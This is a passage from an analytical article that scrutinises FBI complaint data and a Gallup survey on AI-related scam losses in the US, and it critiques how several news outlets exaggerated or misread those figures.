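| Other AI-related complaints | 18,008 | $261 million | $14,500 |
| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
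| All other complaints | 935,613 | $12.23 billion | $13,100 |

Investment fraud accounts for 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. If it had made up 7% of the AI complaints too, their average loss would have been about $24,000. The data therefore don't show that AI doubles the amount a scammer can take from a victim.

The FBI says investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities endorsing a scheme. Victims lost much less to better-known uses of AI. Romance and other confidence scams with a likely link to AI cost them $19 million, and "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate the voice of a relative in trouble, cost them just over $5 million.

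The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses were $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if every victim had recognised AI correctly and most of the scams hadn't used it.

The figures also cannot show whether AI fraud is growing. The FBI's tables for people aged 60 and over mark the AI descriptor as not captured in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier number to compare with.

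The Consumer Federation of America nevertheless used the category to make a national estimate. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), a blog post on the Federation's report, puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is the FBI's $893 million times 7.1, the multiplier the Federation used for all internet crime, which again treats the share of victims who report as the share of dollars reported. The post adds the $6.3 billion to the other losses, but the $148 billion total already includes it. The similarity between the $6.3 billion and $8.2 billion figures is not evidence that either is accurate.

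### 1.9 million victims and 22,364 complaints

If 12% of Gallup's 15.5 million personal victims encountered AI, that is about 1.86 million people. This is 83 for every AI-related complaint to the FBI, but that doesn't mean 99% of AI scams go unreported.

Most of the gap exists because few scam victims complain to IC3, whether or not AI was involved. The FBI received about 286,000 complaints in the crime types closest to Gallup's definition, or one for every 54 personal victims in the survey's estimate. If 12% of those complaints had mentioned AI, there would have been about 34,000 AI-related complaints. The FBI lists only about 7,400, or 2.6% of the complaints in these crime types.

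Its breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints, leaving about 8,900 without a type. Even if all of these belonged with the 7,400, the total would still be less than half of 34,000.

The way the two organisations collected the information could explain the rest. Gallup asked everyone who described a scam about AI, which prompts people to consider it. Someone writing to the FBI probably cares more about where the money went, and may not mention AI even if they suspect it. People who complain also tend to have lost more than other victims, and AI may be more common or less common in scams with larger losses.

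The gap between the two shares doesn't show which is more accurate. Both depend largely on what victims noticed, so both could miss scams that used a convincing fake voice. The FBI's average loss of $40,000 is too high for the survey's victims. If 1.86 million people had each lost that much, AI scams would have cost $74 billion, more than Gallup's estimate for all scams.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking a random sample of victims for the messages, recordings and web addresses they had kept, and having specialists examine them without knowing whether the victims believed AI was involved, though short texts would still be hard to classify. Computers seized from scammers would show which tools they used, although the groups that police catch may not be typical. A simpler test would be to play real and synthetic voices to Gallup Panel members and count their mistakes. This would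 give rough values for the two error rates in the table above, at least for phone calls. Neither the 12% nor the $893 million is based on such evidence.

### How the figures changed in the press

Gallup didn't present its AI finding as an important result. The report doesn't list it among the key findings, and neither Malek Ash's article on the survey nor the headline of Gallup's press release mentions it.

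Some news outlets gave AI much more weight than the survey did. On 1 July 2026, the Russian state broadcaster RT linked the entire loss to AI in its headline, *AI and deepfakes driving $68 bn US scam epidemic*. The article itself gives the 12% figure, which means that respondents reported no AI in the large majority of scams. RT wrote that this figure may understate the real scale, but did not mention that victims could wrongly suspect AI. Its example of AI fraud was a deepfake video call that cost the British engineering firm Arup more than $25 million in January 2024. The survey does not count that loss because it covers only what US households lost in 2025.

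The headline of Yıldırım's (2026) Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ destekli dolandırıcılık alarmı*, pairs an alarm about AI-supported fraud with the $68 billion figure. The article reported that the research had found a rapid rise in the use of AI, but Gallup published a figure for only one year, which isn't enough to show a rise.

The Chinese news story *2025年约一成美国人遭诈骗共损失680亿美元* (极目新闻, 2026) keeps the 12% separate from the money, but its headline wrongly pairs the household figure, about a tenth of Americans, with the $68 billion total, which covers only personal victims. Dividing that total among a tenth of all adults gives about $2,500 each instead of $4,371.

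News coverage of the FBI's numbers often treated complaints that mentioned AI as proof that AI was used. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* does this in its headline, though the article correctly explains that the complaints "contained references to" AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI wrote only of a "reported AI-nexus". The television station KATC ran a story under a headline about AI-powered scams costing Americans billions, and cited the FBI's total of nearly $21 billion. That total covers all internet crime, and complaints that mention AI account for less than $1 billion of it.

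The largest numerical error, which was unrelated to AI, was ABA Banking Journal's claim that 68% of adults were personally scammed in 2025. The corrected article, *Survey finds many U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026), gives 6%, replaces "most" with "many" in the headline and apologises for the mistake. A quick calculation would have exposed the error, because 68% of adults is about 182 million people, who would have lost nearly $800 billion at Gallup's mean loss of $4,371.
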